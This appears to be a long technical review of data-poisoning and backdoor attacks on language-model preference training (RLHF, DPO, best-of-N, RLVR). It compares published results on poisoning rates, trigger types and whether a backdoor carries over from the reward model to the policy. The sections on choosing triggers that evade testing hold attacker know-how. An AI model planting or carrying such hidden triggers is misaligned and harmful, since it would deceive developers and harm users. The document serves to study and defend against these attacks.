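The arithmetic changes a little if someone flips labels on a topic at random, as Entezami and Naseh's simulated training platform did with hate speech. Flipping a quarter of the labels cuts the gap from 1.10 to 0.51, and the order reverses only when more than half are flipped. That would explain why their mildest attack, which flipped a quarter, did some damage without reversing the reward model's preference.

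### The same situation with real data

Rando and Tramèr tested something very close to this example in 2023. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger to each, and receives two answers from a model that has had no safety training. The annotator then labels the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants to create a universal backdoor that makes the finished chat model give harmful answers. The attacker can't write the answers, and the researchers assume nobody checks the labels. A search for harmful prompts would not expose the attacker, because developers collect such prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

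Rando and Tramèr simulated this on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For each comparison, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so the assumption that an attacker could do both matches how Anthropic collected the data. They picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. The training set had roughly 42,500 comparisons, so poisoning 0.5% of them meant changing 212, almost the same number as in the worked example.

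They then trained reward models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and tested each on about 2,200 comparisons, once with the original prompts and once with the trigger added to every prompt. They kept the honest labels in both tests. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the honest annotator's choice higher, so a low percentage with the trigger means the attack worked.

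| Poisoning rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Test accuracy on ordinary prompts does not reveal the poisoning. All six poisoned 7B models scored slightly higher than the clean one, so a developer choosing among the seven by test accuracy would have picked a poisoned model. With 2,200 comparisons, though, a difference of about a point can be due to chance.

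With the trigger, 212 comparisons were enough to lower the 7B model's accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. The figures then level off at 27% or 28%, which is about as low as they can go. The clean model disagrees with the honest labels on about 27% of the test comparisons, and a model that reversed all its preferences would be right only on those. If reversals are equally likely whether the clean model was right or wrong, a poisoning rate of 0.5% reversed about two thirds of its preferences and a rate of 5% reversed nearly all of them.

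*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) later re-tested the 7B reward model with 10% poisoning that Rando and Tramèr had released. In its backdoor test, the ranking reversed in 92.5% of the 1,580 pairs that the model had ranked correctly at first.

In the experiment, the number of poisoned comparisons mattered a good deal, and the order reversed almost completely only at 4% or 5%. The worked example wrongly predicts a complete reversal however few there are, since no honest comparisons contain the trigger. The difference probably arises because real training stops after a limited number of steps, which limits how much 212 comparisons can change the reward model.

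If that's right, the number of poisoned comparisons may matter more than the rate, and an attacker wouldn't need many more to poison a much larger dataset. But Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, so the number and the rate always rose together, and we can't tell from their results which one matters.

### What the reward model had learned

Accuracy only measures which answer scored higher. Rando and Tramèr also measured the gap between the two scores in each pair, with and without the trigger. In the clean models the two gaps were closely correlated, so the trigger made no difference. As the poisoning rate rose, the correlation turned negative. With the trigger, the model clearly favoured the harmful answer in the pairs where, without it, the model had been most confident about which answer was harmless.

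This is roughly what the toy formula predicts. The models could still tell harmful from harmless well, but had learned to rank them in reverse. If the trigger had only confused them, the gaps would have been small and scattered.

The researchers also tried to make the attack more efficient by poisoning only the conversations that a clean reward model judged most harmful. This helped little. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, it did worse than choosing at random, leaving accuracy with the trigger at 49.1% instead of 42.5%. At 3% it did better, at 29.0% instead of 38.2%, and from 4% upwards the two methods were within about a point of each other. This is bad news for defenders, because an attacker with an invented trigger doesn't need to see the dataset or choose comparisons skillfully.

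In other runs, the attacker poisoned only prompts about a single harmful subject. This was weaker than random poisoning at a 0.5% poisoning rate, with accuracy at 54.4%, but about as strong at 3% and above. The researchers tested all their models on the same broad set of prompts, so the reversal seems to have spread well beyond the attacker's chosen subject, as it does in the toy formula. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, gave similar results.

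Model size made no clear difference either, although two sizes of one model family is a thin basis for saying so.

These results have some limitations. The researchers built their reward models on language models already fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the poisoned data, so the poison could enter during both fine-tuning and reward-model training, though they say the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. The answers in the dataset came from Anthropic's models rather than the ones under attack, and a developer who collects fresh comparisons during training might see a different pattern. The results also cover only reward models. Transferring the backdoor to the policy was much harder and required a poisoning rate of around 5%.

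### Attackers who can only change the labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, object that annotators can typically change only the rankings, and that a strange string in the prompts would be easy to find. The first objection holds for many projects, though not for HH-RLHF, whose annotators wrote their own prompts. *RLHFPoison* therefore studies an attacker who only flips labels, leaving every prompt and answer unchanged. The trigger is a common question word at the start of the prompt, which a filter for strange strings would not catch.

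The attacker's goal was to make the model write longer answers. Longer answers are less alarming than harmful advice, but they cost users more because companies charge for language models by the token. The attack can also succeed without noticeably reducing the model's safety, which is what most tests check.

The researchers used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness, and LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of the model that Rando and Tramèr used. They flipped the labels on 5% of the comparisons. In some runs they chose these comparisons at random from those that suited the goal, and in others they chose them with a method called RankPoison. The table shows how the resulting reward models ranked pairs of test answers.

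| Training labels | Longer answer ranked higher, with trigger | Longer answer ranked higher, without trigger | Safer answer ranked higher, with trigger | Safer answer ranked higher, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.9% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| 5% flipped, random choice | 58.6% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 70.1% |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 64.8% | 44.3% | 60.2% | 70.1% |

With the trigger present, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in nearly two thirds of cases, up from a third. Almost nothing changed when the trigger was absent.

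This trigger wasn't rare, so many unflipped comparisons also contained it. The worked example helps to explain why the attack still succeeded. The question word appears in fewer than a quarter of the prompts, so flips that make up 5% of the whole dataset make up more than a fifth of the comparisons with that word. If about a third of those comparisons already favoured the longer answer, flipping another fifth produces a small majority for it. The attacker needed to flip only a minority of the comparisons containing the trigger, but that still meant around 16,500 flips if the researchers trained on the full dataset, far more than Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed.

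The attack also lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety by about 11 points on prompts with the question word. Because those prompts are a minority, its overall safety accuracy would drop by less than three points, and a developer would have to break the results down by the form of the question to see where the loss came from.

In the policy trained on this reward model, the effects were less confined to prompts with the trigger. The policy gave longer answers than the clean policy to 70% of prompts with the trigger, but also to 54% of those without it. Harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, even though the reward model's safety accuracy on such prompts hadn't fallen. Wang and colleagues say they can't explain this mismatch, but it means that a reward model can look unaffected on ordinary prompts and still produce a policy that behaves differently on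 them.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without a trigger, so all the honest labels counteracted the flips. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point. A larger model and a second dataset gave similar results. At 1%, or about 3,300 flips, the attack failed. Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 poisoned comparisons to reverse a reward model's preference. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured failure in the finished policy, but the contrast is in the direction we would expect from the worked example.

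The RankPoison attacker could also see the entire dataset and choose flips from all of it, which a real annotator could not do. The researchers call this a worst case and suggest that later work should limit the attacker to a small portion of the data.

### When the target is a particular answer

An attacker may want one answer to win regardless of the prompt. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied label-flipping attacks that promote or demote a chosen answer. They measured success by the extent to which the reward model scored the target above the alternatives, or below them for a demotion. To make the task hard, they promoted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest.

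With a reward model built on LLaMA-7B and a smaller version of the same safety dataset, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 in a set of 30,000 comparisons, gave a 100% success rate in both directions. Accuracy on the test comparisons hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues attribute this attack's success to repeated answers in the dataset, though it seems more powerful than the others because it needs neither a trigger nor control of the prompts. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many of its comparisons contain identical or nearly identical answers. An attacker can therefore outweigh the honest labels on one answer by flipping very few labels on its near-copies. The answer then acts as a trigger, because it marks off a small region of the data that the attacker can dominate.

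The result therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and experiments in other fields confirm this. In a recommendation system built from Amazon reviews, the researchers had to flip 5% of the labels for complete success. In three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels promoted the target in about 90% of cases for one robot but just over 50% for the other two. The language experiment was also the only one they ran once instead of five times, because of its cost, so the 0.3% figure is best read as an indication of how vulnerable a repetitive dataset can be.

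On the recommendation data, the attack succeeded completely at 5% poisoning when the reward model was a neural network. With a linear model, which has much less freedom to make exceptions, it did not succeed completely until 10%. The linear model's test accuracy was less than a percentage point lower. A linear model could not serve as the reward model for a modern chat model, but the comparison supports the idea that flexibility is part of the problem, since an attacker can only teach a reward model exceptions that it is able to represent.

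Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the full safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons. If the work was evenly divided, four of them would have supplied nearly 6% of it. They could have corrupted only the comparisons they labelled, whereas the attackers in most of these experiments could choose from the whole dataset. But when the researchers hid part of the data from the attacker in the robot tasks and in some video games, the attack's success rate fell only slowly.

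### Later results

All of these language experiments used small models from 2023, and no published test has repeated them on the reward models behind current commercial products. Later research on other open models found similar effects. *SAFER* (2025) reports that targeted label flips at rates between 0.5% and 5% made a reward model substantially worse at judging safety, while its performance on ordinary chat held steady.

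The same reasoning should apply to DPO, whose loss has the same form as the reward model's. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used for DPO, with a topic as the trigger. The models learned to rank the answers in the poisoned comparisons as the attacker wanted, but when they wrote answers to new prompts on the topic, they produced what the attacker wanted only some of the time. Models learn the attacker's rankings from poisoned comparisons more readily than they learn to write the answers the attacker wants.

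Where a fixed rule can score the answers, there may be no comparisons to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and updates the policy based on their relative scores. The protection comes from the fixed rule, so if a developer uses GRPO with a reward model trained on people's comparisons, the reversal described above can still enter through the reward model.

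## Estimating how much corruption reaches the finished model

Users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so a corrupted reward model does harm only if the policy learns from it. Under PPO, the policy may not pick up the corruption, because it learns from answers it generates itself.

### What PPO needs before it can teach a failure

Suppose the policy can answer a prompt containing the trigger in only two ways, harmfully or harmlessly. Let $q$ be the probability of the harmful answer, and let $g$ be the amount by which the corrupted reward model scores it above the harmless one. Write $\ell = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for the log-odds of a harmful answer, and $\ell_0$ for the same quantity in the reference model. Differentiating the PPO objective with respect to $\ell$ gives the strength of the push towards harmful answers:

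$$q(1-q)\,\big[\,g-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)\,\big]$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ appears because the policy has to produce a behaviour before a reward can reinforce it. It equals 0.25 when half the answers are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are, so the push is about 25 times weaker in the second case. Real training is less favourable to the attacker than the formula implies, because PPO estimates the push from a limited number of answers. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, a poisoning rate of 5% gives the policy about 2,100 prompts with the trigger. If the policy writes one answer to each and 1% of the answers are harmful, training has about 21 harmful answers to reward, compared with about two at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

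The gap $g$ has to be positive for the answers that this policy writes. These answers may be milder than the harmful ones in the poisoned comparisons, and the reward model may not favour them.

The term $\beta(\ell-\ell_0)$ comes from the KL penalty, and it stops $\ell$ from changing further once $\ell = \ell_0 + g/\beta$. If the reference model answers harmfully 1% of the time and $g$ is 1, the trained policy answers harmfully 99.5% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, but 7% when $\beta$ is 0.5.

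This happens only if prompts with the trigger appear during PPO. Rando and Tramèr assumed they would, because Anthropic's published method reuses the comparison prompts at this stage. A developer who uses separate prompts keeps an invented trigger out of PPO, unless the attacker can supply those prompts too. A trigger that is an ordinary topic is harder to keep out, because honest people also ask about it.

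### The rate at which the backdoor appeared

Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against poisoned 7B reward models. They gave each policy 224 test prompts, once with the trigger and once without, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring, so only the answers could affect the result.

The backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. The average score on ordinary prompts held steady.

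A 3% poisoning rate produced the backdoor in two variations of the standard setup, though not in the standard setup itself. In the first, the researchers ran PPO through the data twice instead of once, and the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. In the second, they concentrated all the poison on one harmful subject. The resulting policy misbehaved on prompts about that subject but seldom on others, whereas the reward models had generalized the reversal from one subject to many. The policy was trained with the trigger only on prompts about that subject, which probably explains the difference.

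Rando and Tramèr also trained policies by supervised fine-tuning alone, on data with 5% and 10% poisoning, and the backdoor didn't generalize to new prompts. Reinforcement learning therefore made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made successful backdoors universal.

They suspect that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among annotators. They also mention an explanation that seems more direct to me, which is that less poison gives the policy fewer prompts on which harmful answers earn a high score, so it has less chance to learn to give them.

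The 5% threshold comes from a fragile training process. In the published examples, the clean policies answered one harmful prompt with "Sorry, what?", and the policies trained with 10% poisoning answered ordinary prompts with only three dots. These answers are harmless, so a harmlessness reward model wouldn't be expected to penalize them, but users would quickly complain. A better-trained policy might learn the backdoor at a different rate, which could be higher or lower.

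### How strongly the reward model must favour the failure

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how often the policy has to produce a behaviour, and how strongly the reward model has to favour it, before an attack succeeds. Their attacker adds finished comparisons to a public dataset to make the policy praise or criticise a chosen company, organisation or group of people. The attack has no trigger. The researchers used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one.

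The poisoned comparisons made up 1% of a dataset drawn from Reddit and 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The researchers called an attack successful if the intended mentions increased from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. It reached at least 95% of answers in ten of twelve cases, while criticism stayed at 3% or below in five cases.

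Attacks succeeded whenever the policy already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model preferred the attacker's answers to good honest ones at least 82.8% of the time. These thresholds come from 24 attacks on a single 11-billion-parameter model, so other models will have different ones, but they suggest why a reward model can have a backdoor that its policy never learns. At 0.5% poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model preferred the wrong answer in only 57.5% of pairs with the trigger.

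### What changes with DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy can learn the bad behaviour without first producing it by chance. We might therefore expect an attacker to need far less poisoned data.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this with the same HH-RLHF harmlessness comparisons and the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr. When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, the attack on DPO required poisoning 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as for PPO. The requirement fell to about 0.5%, or 212 comparisons, only when the attacker had full access to the model and used it to choose which comparisons to poison.

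The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts containing the trigger. A pass means training once through all the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random choice, 2 passes | Random choice, 5 passes | Choice with access to the model, 2 passes | Choice with access to the model, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
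| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

The claim that corrupting 0.5% of the data is enough rests on the results after five passes, when it did as much damage as corrupting 4% chosen at random. After two passes, it did almost no damage. It fell somewhat short of the random 4% even after five passes on the researchers' other measure, a score from a clean reward model. It was also much weaker than corrupting 4% chosen with access to the model.

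The most effective comparisons to poison differed by model, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. A hired annotator sees neither the model's parameters nor most of the dataset, so the random columns better show what an annotator could do. The other columns are more relevant to someone inside the company or to the operator of a training platform.

### Why a conditional failure needs less poison

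Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the model harmful in general without a trigger, even with access to the model. When they flipped labels at random, they had to flip about 50% to get the same effect.

The arithmetic from the previous section gives similar numbers. Flipping labels at random reverses a majority only if more than half are flipped. But if honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 75% of the time and the attacker flips only labels that favour it, flipping 25% of all labels is enough. The close match is partly luck, since the experiment measured how harmful the model became, not whether a majority had reversed. An attacker who invents a trigger doesn't have to reverse a majority, because no honest labels count against the trigger.

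The attacks in *Best-of-Venom* succeeded even without a trigger at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, because hardly any honest comparisons bore on whether an answer should praise a particular soft drink. An attack needs more poisoned data when honest comparisons contradict it. A trigger is one way to avoid that conflict, and it also hides the result. Without one, the policies in *Best-of-Venom* praised the chosen name in answers to almost everything, which a developer would notice within minutes.

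### Preferring an answer without writing it

Poisoning DPO's training data may not make the model more likely to write the answer the attacker marked as preferred, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 15, the difference moves by 10 in the intended direction and the loss falls, but the model becomes less likely to write either answer.

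This may explain why the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned the attacker's rankings more readily than they wrote the attacker's answers. Poisoned pairs made up 10% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. Their prompts were about AI, and their preferred answers added an unrequested negative opinion of AI.

| Model | Poisoned training pairs ranked the attacker's way, before and after DPO | New prompts on the topic that drew the negative opinion, before and after DPO | Change in helpfulness score |
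|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% | +1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% | +18.3 points |

An investigator who checked only how a model ranks suspicious pairs would overestimate the danger to users. But Qwen's helpfulness score improved a lot during the same training, so a developer would have had good reason to keep the model. The 7% figure is rough because the researchers ran each experiment only once.

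In the same study's main experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, poisoning rates of 2% to 10% made the attack succeed on 82% to 100% of unseen prompts with the trigger. In one task, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 were enough for a success rate of at least 99%. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, by contrast, didn't generalise after supervised fine-tuning, but the tasks were very different. The later study taught models to choose a fixed answer option, label a text as negative or refuse a harmless request, all of which require nearly the same output every time, whereas a universal backdoor has to produce a different harmful answer for every request.

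A developer might accept poisoned data because it can improve benchmark scores. The study's researchers designed their datasets to raise scores on a public benchmark as well as to plant the backdoor, and the score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

### How much the result depends on the model

Most of these studies used only a few models, so their thresholds may not apply to others. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and, on one model, also tested four related algorithms, which gave broadly similar results.

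In the first type of attack Fu and colleagues tested, content injection, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompts in 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and rewrites the preferred answers to mention a brand or a political subject. They measured how much more often the finished model mentioned the target when the trigger was present, compared with a clean model. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

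A model with a low average increase can still be very vulnerable to some attacks. At the same poisoning rate, Llama-2-7B's mentions of one target rose by 4 percentage points and its mentions of another rose by 96. With Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger raised the increase for one brand from 6 points to 97. A developer who declares a model safe after seeing one attack fail could therefore be badly wrong.

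Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points in the 7B model and 12 in the 13B model. The poisoning also affected the 13B model's responses without the trigger, changing its mentions of one brand by 16 points.

The other attack, called alignment deterioration, flips labels to worsen one quality of the model's answers when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and scored the finished models with an open reward model. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty never fell by more than 12. Under this attack, the average loss for the Qwen-2.5 models grew with every increase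 in size, from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion. One possible reason is that larger models start with better answers, so their scores can drop more. Some of these backdoors also responded to dates and version numbers that weren't in the poisoned data.

Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models and fitted the equation

$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

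where $f$ is the share of answers that mention the target and $r$ is the poisoning rate. For Llama-3-8B and one brand, $a$ was about 143, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the mentions by about four. The other fits ranged from slightly under two to about six.

The equation predicts only a small effect at low poisoning rates, although they conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model dramatically. With $a$ at 143, a rate of 0.1% makes mentions only about 15% more frequent than with no poison, which few people would notice if the model rarely mentioned the brand before. Most of the damage occurs at poisoning rates above 1%.

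The equation is also only a rough description. For Llama-3-8B and a political target, a poisoning rate of 3% would give an impossible result, with the target appearing in 189% of answers. The published graph also has logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line would mean a different kind of relation from the one in the equation. These fits are a poor basis for estimating a safe poisoning rate for another model.

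### Rewards that a program checks

A fixed scoring rule leaves no comparisons to corrupt, but an attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics, science or programming. They left the checking program alone and added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, about 2% of each set.

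They tested five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On average, the share of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 14% before training to 69% afterwards. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe and as good at solving problems as models trained on clean data. The paper's abstract reports an average safety loss of 73%, but harmful answers increased by 55 percentage points in its main results.

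The push formula helps explain why 200 prompts had such a large effect. The models already gave harmful answers to about one in seven prompts containing the trigger, so training had some to reinforce from the start. They also wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, for a total of 8,000 answers to the poisoned prompts alone.

Whoever supplies the training problems could carry out this attack, so developers who have replaced human judgement with automatic checks still need to monitor where those problems come from.

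### Share or number

Anyone turning these results into a security requirement has to know whether an attacker must corrupt a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Five per cent of Rando and Tramèr's dataset is about 2,100 comparisons. Suppose a developer has a million comparisons and each annotator labels 100 a day. Poisoning 5 per cent of them would take 50,000 comparisons, or 500 days of one annotator's work, while poisoning 2,100 would take 21 days.

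The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made each model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

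There is good reason to doubt that 250 poisoned examples would be enough in preference training. In pretraining, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to reproduce, and almost nothing else in the data involves the trigger. Under PPO, the policy has to find the bad behaviour through its own sampling, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than giving harmful answers on any subject. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 4% of the data, or about 1,700 comparisons, did not produce a working backdoor in the policy. The number needed therefore differs between kinds of training, though it could still be constant within one kind.

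Rando and Tramèr think the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the policy is trained on. With 3% poisoning and two passes of PPO, the policy was trained on about 2,550 prompts with the trigger, counting repeats. With 5% and one pass, it was trained on about 2,130, yet the backdoor was stronger. But the 5% dataset also contained more distinct poisoned prompts, and its reward model had a more complete reversal. Either difference could explain the stronger backdoor, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

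A better experiment would hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the amount of honest data around them. Guo and colleagues came close. Their attack succeeded 67% of the time on average when they trained on the 200 poisoned prompts alone and 69% when they added thousands of honest problems, so dilution had no visible effect. The attack through user ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* also survived dilution, at least on multiple-choice questions. Neither experiment used comparisons and PPO, so the effect of dilution in the case that matters most for RLHF is still unknown.

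Whether the number or the share of poisoned comparisons matters more may depend on how long the developer trains. If training always runs once through the whole dataset, the model sees every poisoned comparison once, however many honest ones there are, so the number should matter more. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, adding honest comparisons means the model sees fewer poisoned ones, so the share should matter more. The share would also matter if honest comparisons contained the trigger, as they do when the trigger is a common topic.

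Until someone runs that experiment, a developer with a very large dataset shouldn't treat a low poisoning rate as protection. It is safer to assume a few thousand poisoned comparisons on one invented trigger could be enough, and perhaps a few hundred if the attacker knows the model.

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so the last column below shows which of them can reasonably stand side by side.

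| Study | Training method | What the attacker corrupted | Amount | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Prompts and labels | 5%, about 2,100 comparisons | Universal backdoor appears | Random poisoning under DPO: same dataset and goal |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random choice | DPO | Prompts and labels | 4–5% | Universal backdoor appears | The PPO result above |
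| Pathmanathan and colleagues, access to the model | DPO | Prompts and labels | 0.5%, 212 comparisons | After five passes, about as harmful as 4% at random | Other DPO results from the same study |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | DPO | Labels | 25% | Same effect as 50% at random | Other DPO results from the same study |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | DPO | Prompts and answers | 3% | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 81.9 points | BenchDoor, loosely: same source of data, different failure |
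| Fu and colleagues, alignment deterioration | DPO | Prompts and labels | 5% | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points | Only the 22 models within the study |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | Whole comparisons on one topic | 10% | Success on 30% and 7% of new prompts | Content injection, loosely |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N | Whole comparisons, no trigger | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed | None directly: the failure is not hidden |
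| Guo and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Training prompts | 200 prompts, about 2% | Harmful answers rise from 14% to 69% | None directly: there are no comparisons |

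## Listing the kinds of prompt that could set off the failure

Many of the backdoors described so far used a fixed string as the trigger, so a defender might start by searching the training prompts for odd text that recurs. That search would probably have caught Rando and Tramèr's attack, but it would miss one whose trigger is a subject, a mood or a date, because nothing in those prompts looks unusual.

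The table sorts triggers into five kinds. The studies below did not measure how often their triggers occur in real conversations, so the frequencies are rough guesses.

| Kind of trigger | How often ordinary prompts contain it | What hides it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Almost never if the attacker invents it, often if it is a common word | Nobody types an invented string by accident | The same odd text recurs in the training prompts |
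| Topic or named entity | Anything from one prompt in a hundred to one in a million | The prompts look normal, and tests may not cover the subject | Users ask about it, and testers can list subjects in advance |
| Tone or style | Often for mild annoyance, rarely for rage | Test prompts are mostly calm, and the wording varies | Testers rewrite the same prompts in other tones |
| Stated date or version | Hardly ever before the chosen date, then possibly in every prompt | Tests before that date come out clean | Testers run the same prompts with later dates |
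| Kind of user | As often as that group uses the product | Testers seldom resemble the group | Testers ask the same question as different users |

If a share $f$ of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, a test needs about $3/f$ prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. That means about 300 prompts if the trigger appears in 1 of every 100 prompts, and about 30,000 if it appears in 1 of every 10,000.

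### Fixed strings

An invented string stays hidden after release because ordinary users never type it. Only people who know the string can set off the failure, so this kind of trigger suits an attacker who wants private access to a misbehaving model better than one who wants to harm the public.

An attacker can use ordinary words to make the trigger less conspicuous, but the attack then tends to become less reliable. Fu and colleagues repeated one of their brand-promotion attacks with eight different triggers. Three strings unrelated to the surrounding conversation raised mentions of the brand by 85 to 97 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, and by 96 to nearly 100 in Qwen-1.5-14B. A common polite word raised them by only 7 and 3 points. That word probably appeared in honest prompts too, so the honest comparisons counteracted the attacker's. But another everyday word raised mentions by 57 and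 88 points, so a defender can't rely on effective triggers looking strange.

A tester who guesses a trigger string almost correctly may or may not set off the failure. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. With one trigger, the model learned to respond to a single token and also responded to a range of similar strings. With another, it learned a longer sequence and responded only to close variants. The second backdoor worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the first, but a tester would be much less likely to find it by chance. The experiment didn't use preference data, so we can't assume the same figures apply to poisoned feedback.

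### Topics and named entities

A common topic is a poor trigger because the attacker has to outweigh many honest comparisons about it. Few honest comparisons cover a rare topic, such as one drug interaction or one small company, and the tests are also likely to omit it.

Users will run into the failure eventually, but they may not recognise it. Suppose a product answers ten million prompts a day and one in 100,000 concerns the attacker's subject. A hundred people a day then get a bad answer, but each sees only one and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

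Testers can at least list subjects and start with those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The list has to be detailed, because Rando and Tramèr's single-topic backdoor rarely affected the policy's answers on other subjects. No list could cover every named entity, however.

### Tone and style

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ties the failure to the prompt's emotional tone. The attacker is an annotator who adds angry sentences to violent requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The trained model should then give harmful answers to requests that are both violent and angry, however the anger is worded.

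The researchers trained six open models on HH-RLHF with DPO, poisoning 1% or 10% of the comparisons. They also trained models with a single rare token as the trigger. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to violent requests that contained angry sentences not seen in training.

| Model | 1% poisoned, rare token | 1% poisoned, varied anger | 10% poisoned, rare token | 10% poisoned, varied anger |
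|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 20.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.0% | 56.0% | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 38.8% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9% | 68.8% | 45.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.7% | 65.7% | 53.2% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 71.7% | 51.2% | 85.6% |

The models trained on varied anger gave harmful answers to new angry sentences about as often as to familiar ones. With 10% poisoning, they gave harmful answers 78% to 87% of the time when the anger was about subjects absent from the training sentences. Fear worked as well as anger in the two models tested with it. The attack was slightly weaker under PPO, succeeding 69% and 75% of the time in two models with 10% poisoning.

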